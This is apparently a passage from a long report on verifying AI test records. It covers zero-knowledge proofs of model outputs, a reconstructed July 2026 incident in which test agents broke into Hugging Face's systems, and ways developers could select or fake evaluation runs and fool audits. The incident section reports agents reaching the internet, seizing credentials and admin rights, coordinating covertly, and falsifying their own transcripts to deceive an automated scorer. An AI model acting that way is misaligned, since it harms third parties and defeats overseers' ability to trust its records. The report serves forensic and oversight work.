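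*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a different approach, developed for international agreements. The approach assumes that a party cheats only when it expects to get away with it. Against such a party, the inspector can rely on several imperfect checks combined with random sampling, and needs to catch only one instance of cheating. For the biology test, an inspector could replay a few randomly chosen answers on a separate machine and check whether checkpoint A produces them.

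A weakness of this approach, according to the same essay, is that a mismatched hash doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. A developer could blame every mismatch on a fault, but an inspector who treated every mismatch as cheating would soon accuse someone innocent. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how many unexplained mismatches are too many.

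### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A developer can prove mathematically that a model gave a certain answer, without relying on attested hardware. It first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much as a hash does. For each answer, it then computes a proof that it has weights matching the commitment and that running the stated calculation with them on the prompt gives that answer. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. The proof is zero-knowledge if the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

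The checker doesn't repeat the model's work. Most of that work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking a product is much quicker than computing it. Take two small tables:

X = (1, 2 / 3, 4) and Y = (2, 0 / 1, 3)

The product of X and Y is (4, 6 / 10, 12), but suppose the developer claims that it is (4, 6 / 10, 13). The checker picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7. Multiplying Y by them gives 10 and 26, and multiplying X by the results gives 62 and 134. If the claim were true, multiplying the claimed product by 5 and 7 would also give 62 and 134, but it gives 62 and 141, so the claim is false.

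For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, and checking it takes 300 million. A false product passes only if the random numbers cancel out the error, which is very unlikely when they come from a large range. A developer that knew the numbers in advance could prepare a false product that passes. Proof systems therefore derive the numbers from a hash of everything the developer has already committed to. They also use more elaborate versions of this check, in which the checker doesn't need to see the tables.

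South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Their software converts a model into a list of equations and, for each output, produces a proof containing a hash of the weights. The developer can publish the outputs and their proofs, which lets anyone recompute the score but reveals every answer, or add a further proof that reveals only the score. A customer who later doubts a reply can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it.

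Cryptographic proofs worked for small models. Proving a single token from a language model with 250,000 weights took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presented the first such proof for an image classifier of realistic size and left language models to future work.

### Faster proofs since 2024

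The systems have since become much faster, and in November 2026 two of them handled models of practical size. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released FlashProve, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai for models with about 30 billion weights.

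| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 46 minutes to prove one token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model, after 986 seconds of preparation |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1.84 tokens per second |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 per second |
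| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 110 tokens per second |

The zkLLM figures come from Karvonen and colleagues. The enclave's figure is how fast a model writes new text without a graphics processor. The Sable and FlashProve figures are how fast each system proves existing text with a modern graphics processor. The last two rows therefore don't mean that proofs are now faster than attested hardware.

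It is fairer to compare each method with running the same model unprotected. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the model's calculation. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. The enclave slowed its model by about a tenth, and even the fivefold slowdown that Schnabl and colleagues expect on graphics processors would be far below either figure.

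A developer runs a test once, so proofs may be affordable for it even if they are too expensive for every customer's question. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. If the biology test had used Qwen2.5 and each of its 200 transcripts had that length, proving them one after another would take about five hours on one graphics processor and cost $12.80. The proofs would take up 26 gigabytes, and checking each one would take about 20 seconds.

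FlashProve would be less suitable for this test at present. Infobae reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which a few web search results could easily exceed. Unlike Sable, however, FlashProve hides the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal the weights completely, so he recommends Sable for models with published weights.

### The calculation in the proof

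Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs one exact answer and ordinary software can't guarantee one due to rounding. Neither system therefore proves the calculation that AI services normally run. Sable's version has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

Occasional disagreements over single tokens make it unlikely that a whole reply will match. Solberg cites disagreement rates of 6.8% and 9.4% for FlashProve on two sets of text. At the lower rate, a 100-token reply would have less than one chance in a thousand of matching throughout, if the disagreements were independent. This helps explain why, in Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

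A developer that tested the whole-number version and served the ordinary one would therefore have the same problem as one that tested B and served C. Song considers this the main flaw of existing proofs, because an honest service may be unable to prove its own replies. Solberg's answer is to serve the whole-number version. His serving software runs as fast as a common compressed format for a single user and at 79% of that format's speed for 32 users at once. The whole-number version loses some accuracy, but the tested and served calculations would be identical to the last digit.

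Song proposes instead to prove a random sample of steps from the ordinary calculation and to allow for rounding. With the default settings, a service could do almost half of the calculation wrongly and still pass. The check would catch a company that replaces the whole model, but a safety test needs a lower limit on the share done wrongly, and Song's figures show that the work required rises steeply as that limit falls. The full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) saves even more work by opening only the values along a path through the network. The check takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, but it leaves most of the calculation unexamined.

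Anyone who relies on a proof also needs to know how much of the reply it covers. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, according to Solberg, and an optional setting covers every token under a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random sampling and where the reply ends.

None of these proofs shows that the test was good or that the developer made no other runs. They also cover less of the test than an enclave, which can run the scoring code, the tools and the model together and sign an attestation covering all three. FlashProve and Sable prove only what the model wrote. To prove the 46%, the developer would also have to prove the scoring model's output, and that model belongs to another company.

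For the deployment link, South and colleagues suggest answering customers immediately and proving a reply later only if someone asks. Random challenges could catch a service that substitutes another model for some requests. If it substitutes one reply in ten, 44 random challenges have a 99% chance of catching at least one. But each proof covers only one reply, and someone has to pay for it.

FlashProve is intended partly for outside evaluators, who could use it to confirm that the public gets the model they tested. But Ticong reports that FlashProve's repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

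## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face attack from logs

In July 2026, a test of dangerous capabilities led to a real attack, and investigators had to work out from the test's records what the models had done. OpenAI was running ExploitGym with its usual safeguards off. The test measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, agents in the test reached the public internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

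### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. Staff linked this to an ExploitGym run, but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI found the connection to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, when it came across Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

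This match required both companies' records. Hugging Face had traces of the intruder, and OpenAI had the transcripts behind them. In those transcripts, agents discussed Hugging Face by name, but apparently nobody had read them in the week since the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs too. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. Once OpenAI looked, the records were good enough to trace agents' misuse of the same server back to 20 April. OpenAI claims the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

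### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI brought in two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study risks from AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

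OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour, but not how far the security breach went, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated.

| Investigator | Main records available | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Traces on its own systems | The agents' transcripts and reasoning |
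| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the main message board, conversations with nine researchers | The internal model, direct access to OpenAI's systems, almost everything before 7 July and after 13 July |
| OpenAI | Its transcripts, servers, alerts and model weights, plus what Hugging Face shared | Whatever the agents or the test software had already erased |

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the joint report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions during drafting. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticises OpenAI for taking credit for an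 independent investigation conducted on such restrictive terms. The commenter wants neutral investigators to have editorial independence and the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after plane crashes, by law if necessary.

### A first sample that missed most of the attack

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The set covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack, though nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to hide the rest.

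The investigators discovered this because the agents had left their messages on a server, which gave a record separate from the transcripts. Each message should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. On the second visit, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

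On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts, and the investigators sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact actions that wrote them and six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the agents in the new set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. The sample alone supports slightly weaker claims. One untraced message in 100 is consistent with agents outside the set having written up to about 5% of all messages, and 93 exact matches are consistent with the transcripts containing between 86% and 97% of the activity.

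Because transcripts were missing, the investigators had also mistaken the word "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage in a joint project. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

### Counting agents and messages

The figure of roughly 1,200 agents closely matches the 1,196 transcripts OpenAI found in a text search. OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the name of the folder that served as the main message board, followed by the two letters that began agents' messages. It found 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Each transcript covers one run, so "1,200 agents" means roughly 1,200 runs of two models.

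Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript to count the agents that had joined the attack. It flagged about 700 agents that either attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly intended to help, such as looking for leaked credentials. Some of them may never have entered Hugging Face's systems.

The number of messages depends on the counting method. OpenAI's 20 July copy of the board had 1.2 million entries that began with the agents' two letters. Most were fragments of files, which agents had split into about 180 pieces on average. The investigators reassembled the fragments and counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They estimated that a few thousand more were among the entries they couldn't classify. These figures are the basis for "over 70,000 messages and files". Another method, in which GPT-5.6 Sol listed the most important messages each agent had read or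 written, gave about 110,000. The investigators consider this too high, partly because it probably included messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

### Missing times, lost activity and false outputs

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for steps where an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and assumed the steps in between were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 12:00 at step 100 and 12:10 at step 200, they would date step 150 to 12:05.

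Wijk and colleagues checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The check makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters. Still, the estimates agree well with the times in OpenAI's report. They place the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at around 9:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI places it at 9:41. However, Wijk and colleagues report that the agent found two credentials, while OpenAI reports 14.

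Some activity is missing from the transcripts. When the software reset an agent's workspace, the latest part of its transcript disappeared, along with the agent's memory of it. One agent later saw messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of activity after agents found the board. An unknown share of the transcripts also end too early.

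More seriously, agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. They believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks honestly, so they tried to deceive it. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false tool outputs. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless graders and monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. The two reports came out on the same day, and the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's beforehand, so they couldn't address the difference. Sealing wouldn't have exposed the false outputs in the transcripts, because they were already false when the software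 recorded them.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because agents had gained administrator rights on the server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. Those rights would have made it easier to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely because they saw several failed attempts to edit or delete messages and no successful ones, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

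The three investigators couldn't read all this material in six days, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. An agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't plainly describe this as deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed any.

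### Which model, which run and why

A few matching credentials and a server name were enough to identify OpenAI, but investigators needed the transcripts to find out which model and run had done what. The message board did not reliably show which agent had written a message, since agents chose their own names. On 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, but Wijk and colleagues found only 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

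From the transcripts, they attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the internal model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. "The internal model" is an imprecise label. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, then found another checkpoint still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Some of the activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July came from a different internal model, whose agents had found keys left behind by earlier agents. Without records that identify the checkpoint used in each run, an investigator could easily attribute one model's actions to another.

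Even a perfect log of one run would be misleading about this attack. One agent found the credentials and posted them, and others used them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. An investigator therefore needs the messages between runs as well as the logs of each run.

The agents' motive is harder to establish than their actions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also describes an attempt to steal solutions. After reading the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked. They couldn't test this by giving the internal model the same task again, because OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its weights. This kept the model from doing further harm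 and preserved it as evidence, but outsiders couldn't examine it.

### The forensic gap in state laws

OpenAI could have kept much less evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain safety incidents but don't specify how developers must investigate them or what evidence they must keep. A company could report an incident on time and then delete the transcripts needed to check its account. New York's repealed requirement to keep records that would allow tests to be repeated would probably not have helped here. It covered tests run before a model's deployment, and OpenAI never meant to deploy the main model involved.

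CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that an American company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

One answer to LaRoche is that other law fills part of the gap. American courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, and can penalise the company for destroying it. This duty would cover OpenAI's records after 20 July, but is much less likely to cover what a company deletes before anyone recognises an incident, such as the transcripts behind the alert of 27 June.

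European law may offer more. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI also disclosed the attack to the European AI Office, and contrasts this with recent doubts about the American state laws. But the article is about reporting, and its full title adds the caveat "If We're Lucky". The European Code's five-year rule for incident documentation doesn't expressly require a company to keep every transcript either.

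### Preserving evidence before and after an incident

Stopping an attack can destroy the evidence of it. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and began to wipe and rebuild the affected machines. This was sensible because the agents still had access. OpenAI mentions preserving the files in the outside storage account, but its description of the response doesn't say whether staff copied the machines' disks before wiping them. Such copies were feasible, since two weeks earlier OpenAI had preserved a compromised server's storage before replacing the server. The new response plan in the report covers who must raise the alarm and who may stop a test, but doesn't list what staff must save first.

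Researchers in digital forensics, the examination of computer evidence, want companies to make such decisions in advance. In *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, Scanlon (2026) calls this forensic readiness and wants regulators to ensure that outsiders can examine AI systems. In *When the AI lies to its own logs*, Fortuna (2026) recommends keeping complete, timestamped prompts and answers and warns against trusting any log that an agent can write to.

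The Hugging Face investigation supports both of Fortuna's recommendations. With timestamps for every action, the investigators wouldn't have had to estimate when things happened. With a separate record of what each tool did, kept on a machine the agents couldn't reach, the investigators could have checked the transcripts for false outputs. Giving every run its own login for shared services would also have let the server record which run wrote each message.

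METR has proposed that companies log all incidents of this kind and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, independent researchers should ideally carry out those investigations or at least review them. The first visit to OpenAI showed why the right to review isn't enough. A law could give investigators a full list of the runs and let them choose which transcripts to read. They could still read them on the company's premises, as the investigators did at OpenAI.

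## How records could be fabricated or selectively kept

In the Hugging Face case, AI agents falsified parts of their own transcripts to deceive an automated scorer. A developer's staff could also mislead the people who rely on a test record by inventing results, editing a log, testing a weaker model or configuration, or keeping only the convenient runs. These methods require different numbers of people and leave different traces.

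### Four ways to mislead

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into 20 practice computer systems, and has set itself a limit of one success. One person could type a false score into a summary. Fabricating a whole log would take more work because it needs 20 believable transcripts, though another model could write those quickly. The evaluation team and the staff who allocate computing time would have to join in or fail to ask why they never saw the test happen. An inspector could notice that the company's computers have no record of the test, or that rerunning it with the same random seeds gives different answers.

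One employee with permission to change the file can edit a genuine log. Colleagues who watched the run may remember the real score, so they would have to stay silent. Backup copies, messages sent on the day of the run, and any seal the developer made before the edit can also reveal the change.

Someone can get a lower score without falsifying any records by having a weaker model or configuration tested. The person who chooses the checkpoint, time limit or number of attempts can do this alone, and the testers may not realise the choice was meant to lower the score. Training a model to fail on purpose would also need help from the training team. A good log shows which checkpoint and settings the testers used, but not why they were chosen. If a manager says a ten-minute limit was meant to save money, an investigator will struggle to prove otherwise.

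One person can keep only the convenient runs by choosing which run goes into the report. The engineers who made the other runs may assume that those were reported too. Every surviving log is genuine, so the evidence of omitted runs is in records of computing jobs, bills from outside services and staff messages about earlier scores.

Neither the dispute over Llama 4's ranking nor the investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that a frontier developer had falsified a safety record required by law. This is weak evidence that developers' records are honest, because the legal duties are new and a successful falsification would not be public. Selective reporting of ordinary test scores is much better documented.

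### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that LMArena let a few companies privately test many unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, its ranking of models by users' votes, and publish only the score of the version they preferred. The paper's data covered about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025.

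The researchers counted these variants by collecting about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Including LMArena's separate ranking for image tasks raises Meta's total to 43. The data included the models' answers about their own identity, which are useful but inconclusive because a company can change them. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* on the NeurIPS website also gives the figure of 27 but mentions only "one provider".

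Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Without access to the private variants' scores, they couldn't measure how much Meta had gained, so they estimated the benefit of such testing in a simulation and in a small experiment on the site.

The simulation drew variants' scores at random around an average of 1,200 and recorded the best. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. These figures can't come from the same settings, because testing more variants should increase the gain. With normally distributed scores, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it.

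LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the gain. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of comparisons, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

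Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is right, since two identical models would differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time if these are the usual 95% intervals. But the researchers' point was that a company benefits from this noise if it can publish only the higher score.

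They also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance is less likely to explain this gap. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help a company find its best variant. This is a fair defence if the company releases that variant, but people couldn't download the version of Llama 4 Maverick that came second.

The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says it published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, lets any provider submit as many variants as it has capacity for, and helped Cohere test nine models before release in early 2025.

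Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and limit private variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena instead planned to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had received 2,000 new votes.

LMArena's best answer to the problem is that new votes gradually replace the lucky ones. A dangerous-capability test usually has no such correction, because public use of the model doesn't add further attempts to the record after a developer files a flattering result.

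### When the lowest score wins

A company wants to publish its highest score on a leaderboard, but it has a reason to publish its lowest score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because a high score may delay the model's release or require expensive safeguards.

Suppose the model in the break-in test truly solves 20% of such tasks, and each attempt is independent. It should solve about four of the 20, well over the limit of one. It still has a small chance of passing by luck:

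- Chance of no successes: 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%
- Chance of exactly one success: 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹, or 5.8%
- Chance of passing: about 7%

If each run has a 6.9% chance of passing, and the developer makes ten independent runs and keeps only the best one, the chance that it can show a pass is 1 − (1 − 0.069)¹⁰, or about 51%.

| Runs made | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 19% |
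| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 76% |

A reader who saw all ten runs would find about 40 successes in 200 attempts, and the chance of ten or fewer successes is less than one in a million. Adding up the runs is enough to correct the result, without proving bad intent.

Selection works only if the score varies from run to run. If the model always solved the same four tasks and always failed the other 16, the developer would gain nothing by repeating the test. Real models are usually less consistent than this, but ten runs of the same 20 tasks would still probably help the developer less than the table suggests. The developer could restore the variation by drawing new tasks each time or changing the prompt.

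A team can also select runs without meaning to deceive anyone. If the score is unexpectedly high, the engineers may look for a fault in the test, find one and rerun the test. If the score is low, they may accept it without looking for faults. Allowing up to three tries like this raises the chance of a false pass from 7% to 19%, even though each decision to rerun may have been reasonable. The remedy is to search equally hard for faults after low scores, and to keep the discarded runs with the reasons they were discarded.

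### Counting the runs

A developer can limit its freedom to report selectively by registering a test plan before the test. For the break-in test, the plan would name the checkpoint, the tasks, the settings, the number of runs and the pass limit, and state what counts as a crash. If publishing the tasks would spoil them, the developer could give a regulator the plan's hash instead. Since 2005, medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance. Some researchers still publish different outcomes from those they registered, so somebody has to compare the plan with the report.

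Registration doesn't stop a developer from trying several configurations informally, finding one that gives low scores and then registering a plan that uses it. Testers need trial runs to find faults, so forbidding them would be unreasonable, but the rules could require the developer to log them too.

Numbering every run makes selective reporting easier to detect. Before loading the model, the test software would request the next number from a register that the testing team can't edit. If the report covers only runs 41 and 44, an auditor can ask about 42 and 43. The register has to issue the number at the start of the run. Otherwise, a tester who saw only two successes in the first 12 tasks would already know that the model had failed, and could stop the run without leaving a gap in the numbers.

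The tester might record the stopped run as a crash. A single crash is weak evidence of this, but an auditor could compare the partial scores of runs recorded as crashes with those of completed runs. Genuine crashes would mostly be unrelated to the model's performance, although long successful attacks might run out of memory more often.

An auditor could look for runs made with other software, which can't be found from the run numbers alone, by comparing the register with the company's computing records. Those records show when each job ran, on which chips and for how long. If the register lists ten runs that should have taken 400 chip-hours in total and the evaluation team used 2,000, the team has to explain the difference.

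This comparison works best for tests that use a lot of computing. Ten hidden attempts at UK AISI's network attack could use up to a billion tokens, which would leave a visible amount of unexplained computing. The invented biology test would produce only about 60,000 tokens, at 300 per answer. A developer could repeat it several times without noticeably raising its computing bill, or could label the jobs as something else.

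When a test is cheap to run, outside services may have a better count of how many times it was run. If one run of a biology test takes 200 scoring requests and the outside scoring company's bill shows 1,000, the developer probably ran the test five times. A developer could avoid leaving this record by using its own scoring model, so a regulator might reasonably prefer an outside one.

A third party could also hold copies of the logs. The test software would send each part of the log to an outside archive as the run proceeds, so nobody could rewrite or discard the run after seeing the score, although the archive would contain only what the software sent. Encryption would keep the archive's staff from reading dangerous content, but the developer could make the copies useless by losing the key, so another party should hold a copy of it.

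### Rerunning a random sample

An inspector can also pick records at random and repeat the tests. If 5% of a large collection of records are false and a repeated test always exposes a false one, repeating 60 tests gives the inspector about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The chance of finding none is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

The number of random checks needed to find a false record depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the size of the collection. Random checks are therefore a good deterrent against routine fraud but much weaker against a single important lie. If one of 2,000 records is false, 60 checks have a 3% chance of including it. An inspector should therefore rerun every test whose result was close to the limit and choose the remaining checks at random.

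A rerun also won't always expose a false record. If it does so only half the time, the chance of finding at least one false record in 60 checks falls from 95% to 78%, and the inspector needs 119 checks to get back to 95%.

To detect selective keeping, an inspector needs new attempts, because an exact replay with the same seeds will confirm the chosen run, which really happened. One new run of 20 tasks may not be enough. If it gives four successes and the recorded run has one, an honest developer could say that it had been lucky, since a gap of that size in that direction appears by chance about 17% of the time. Over 200 new attempts at the same success rate, the model would solve about 40, and the developer could no longer claim that the low score was typical of the model. It could still say that it had made only one run, so the rerun corrects the safety finding without proving fraud.

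### When the audited company knows the questions

Most research on manipulated audits concerns fairness tests of simple yes-or-no classifiers, such as programs that approve loans. A company under audit can change some of the answers it sends to the auditor without changing the service its customers get. To use the same method in a dangerous-capability test, it would replace the model's successes with failures.

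A recent dispute suggests how a company might prepare for such a check. Carrier Management (2025) relays a Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to internal documents, Meta's staff knew that Japanese regulators were using the library as a simple test of its work against scam advertisements. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that users searched for, then removed the scam advertisements that those searches turned up. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Meta rejected a former employee's description of this as "regulatory theatre" and said the removals were genuine enforcement. The search results weren't false, since the advertisements had been removed, but they may have given regulators too favourable a picture of the whole platform.

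An auditor with only one source of answers cannot detect a careful manipulation. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves this for fairness tests in which the auditor can use only an interface that the company controls. If the altered answers meet the required threshold, the auditor learns that the interface complies but nothing about the service customers use.

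Comparing the answers with reference data helps only if the company doesn't know those data. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, show that a company can always construct answers that look fair and honest if it knows what the auditor expects. They recommend that auditors collect their own labelled examples and keep them secret. For the break-in test, an evaluator could keep some tasks private instead of relying on a published set.

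Very few altered answers may be enough. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider a fairness audit with 400 questions, half about each of two groups. A company that exceeds the permitted difference between the groups by one percentage point can pass by changing two answers. If the auditor already knows the true answers to some of the questions, it can use them as hidden checks:

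Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here m is the number of altered answers, n the number of questions, k the number of hidden checks, and q the chance that the company fails to recognise a check. With 5% of answers altered, 60 checks and q at 1, the formula gives 95%, the same as the random reruns. With two of 400 answers altered, five checks and q at 0.8, it gives only 2%.

A safety auditor can make a hidden check more likely to expose altered results by choosing a task it knows the model reliably solves. Suppose the developer turns four successes in 20 into one by hiding three of the four at random. The check then has a 75% chance of exposing the change. The auditor would need to have seen this checkpoint solve the task before, without the developer knowing which task it would use.

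Godinot and colleagues also propose that the auditor hide from the company which answers it will check. The company answers a much larger set of questions, say 2,000, and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them with a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which ones. By their formula, the company would have a 95% chance of passing with 220 changes, instead of two. In their calculations for real datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection, although detection stayed unlikely when one group was very small.

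Changing 220 answers would be enough, but a company might manage with fewer. If it changed only ten of the 2,000 answers, it would remove the excess on average and pass about half the time at best. The method is therefore a stronger deterrent to a company that needs to be sure of passing than to one willing to gamble. It also takes more resources in a safety test than in a loan audit, because running 2,000 long attacks is much more work than having a classifier answer 2,000 questions. And the company could use a weakened model for all the attacks.

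Asking a model more questions doesn't always make up for an auditor's limited access to it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to recognise when a company had answered one question with the model's response to another. Using 1,500 small classifiers, they measured how often a detector ranked a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. Detectors that saw only the final yes or no were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, however many questions the auditor asked. Detectors that saw the model's raw score and all its internal values were right about 69% of the time on average.

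This is partly because Goyal and colleagues made the manipulation hard to spot by choosing plausible substitute answers. Their classifiers were also far simpler than a language model, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in a real safety test. But the result supports giving auditors access to a model's internals when they have reason to doubt its answers.

A model may also withhold correct answers without any help from staff. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on four language models instructed to lie, then tested them on other kinds of lies, such as falsely claiming not to know an answer when the user had harmful intentions. With full access and the most training data, the detectors' average score on the same measure was 99% for the familiar kind of lie and 67% for the new kinds. An auditor therefore can't take a clean result from such a detector as proof that a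 model performed as well as it could.

### Deloitte Brazil's altered papers

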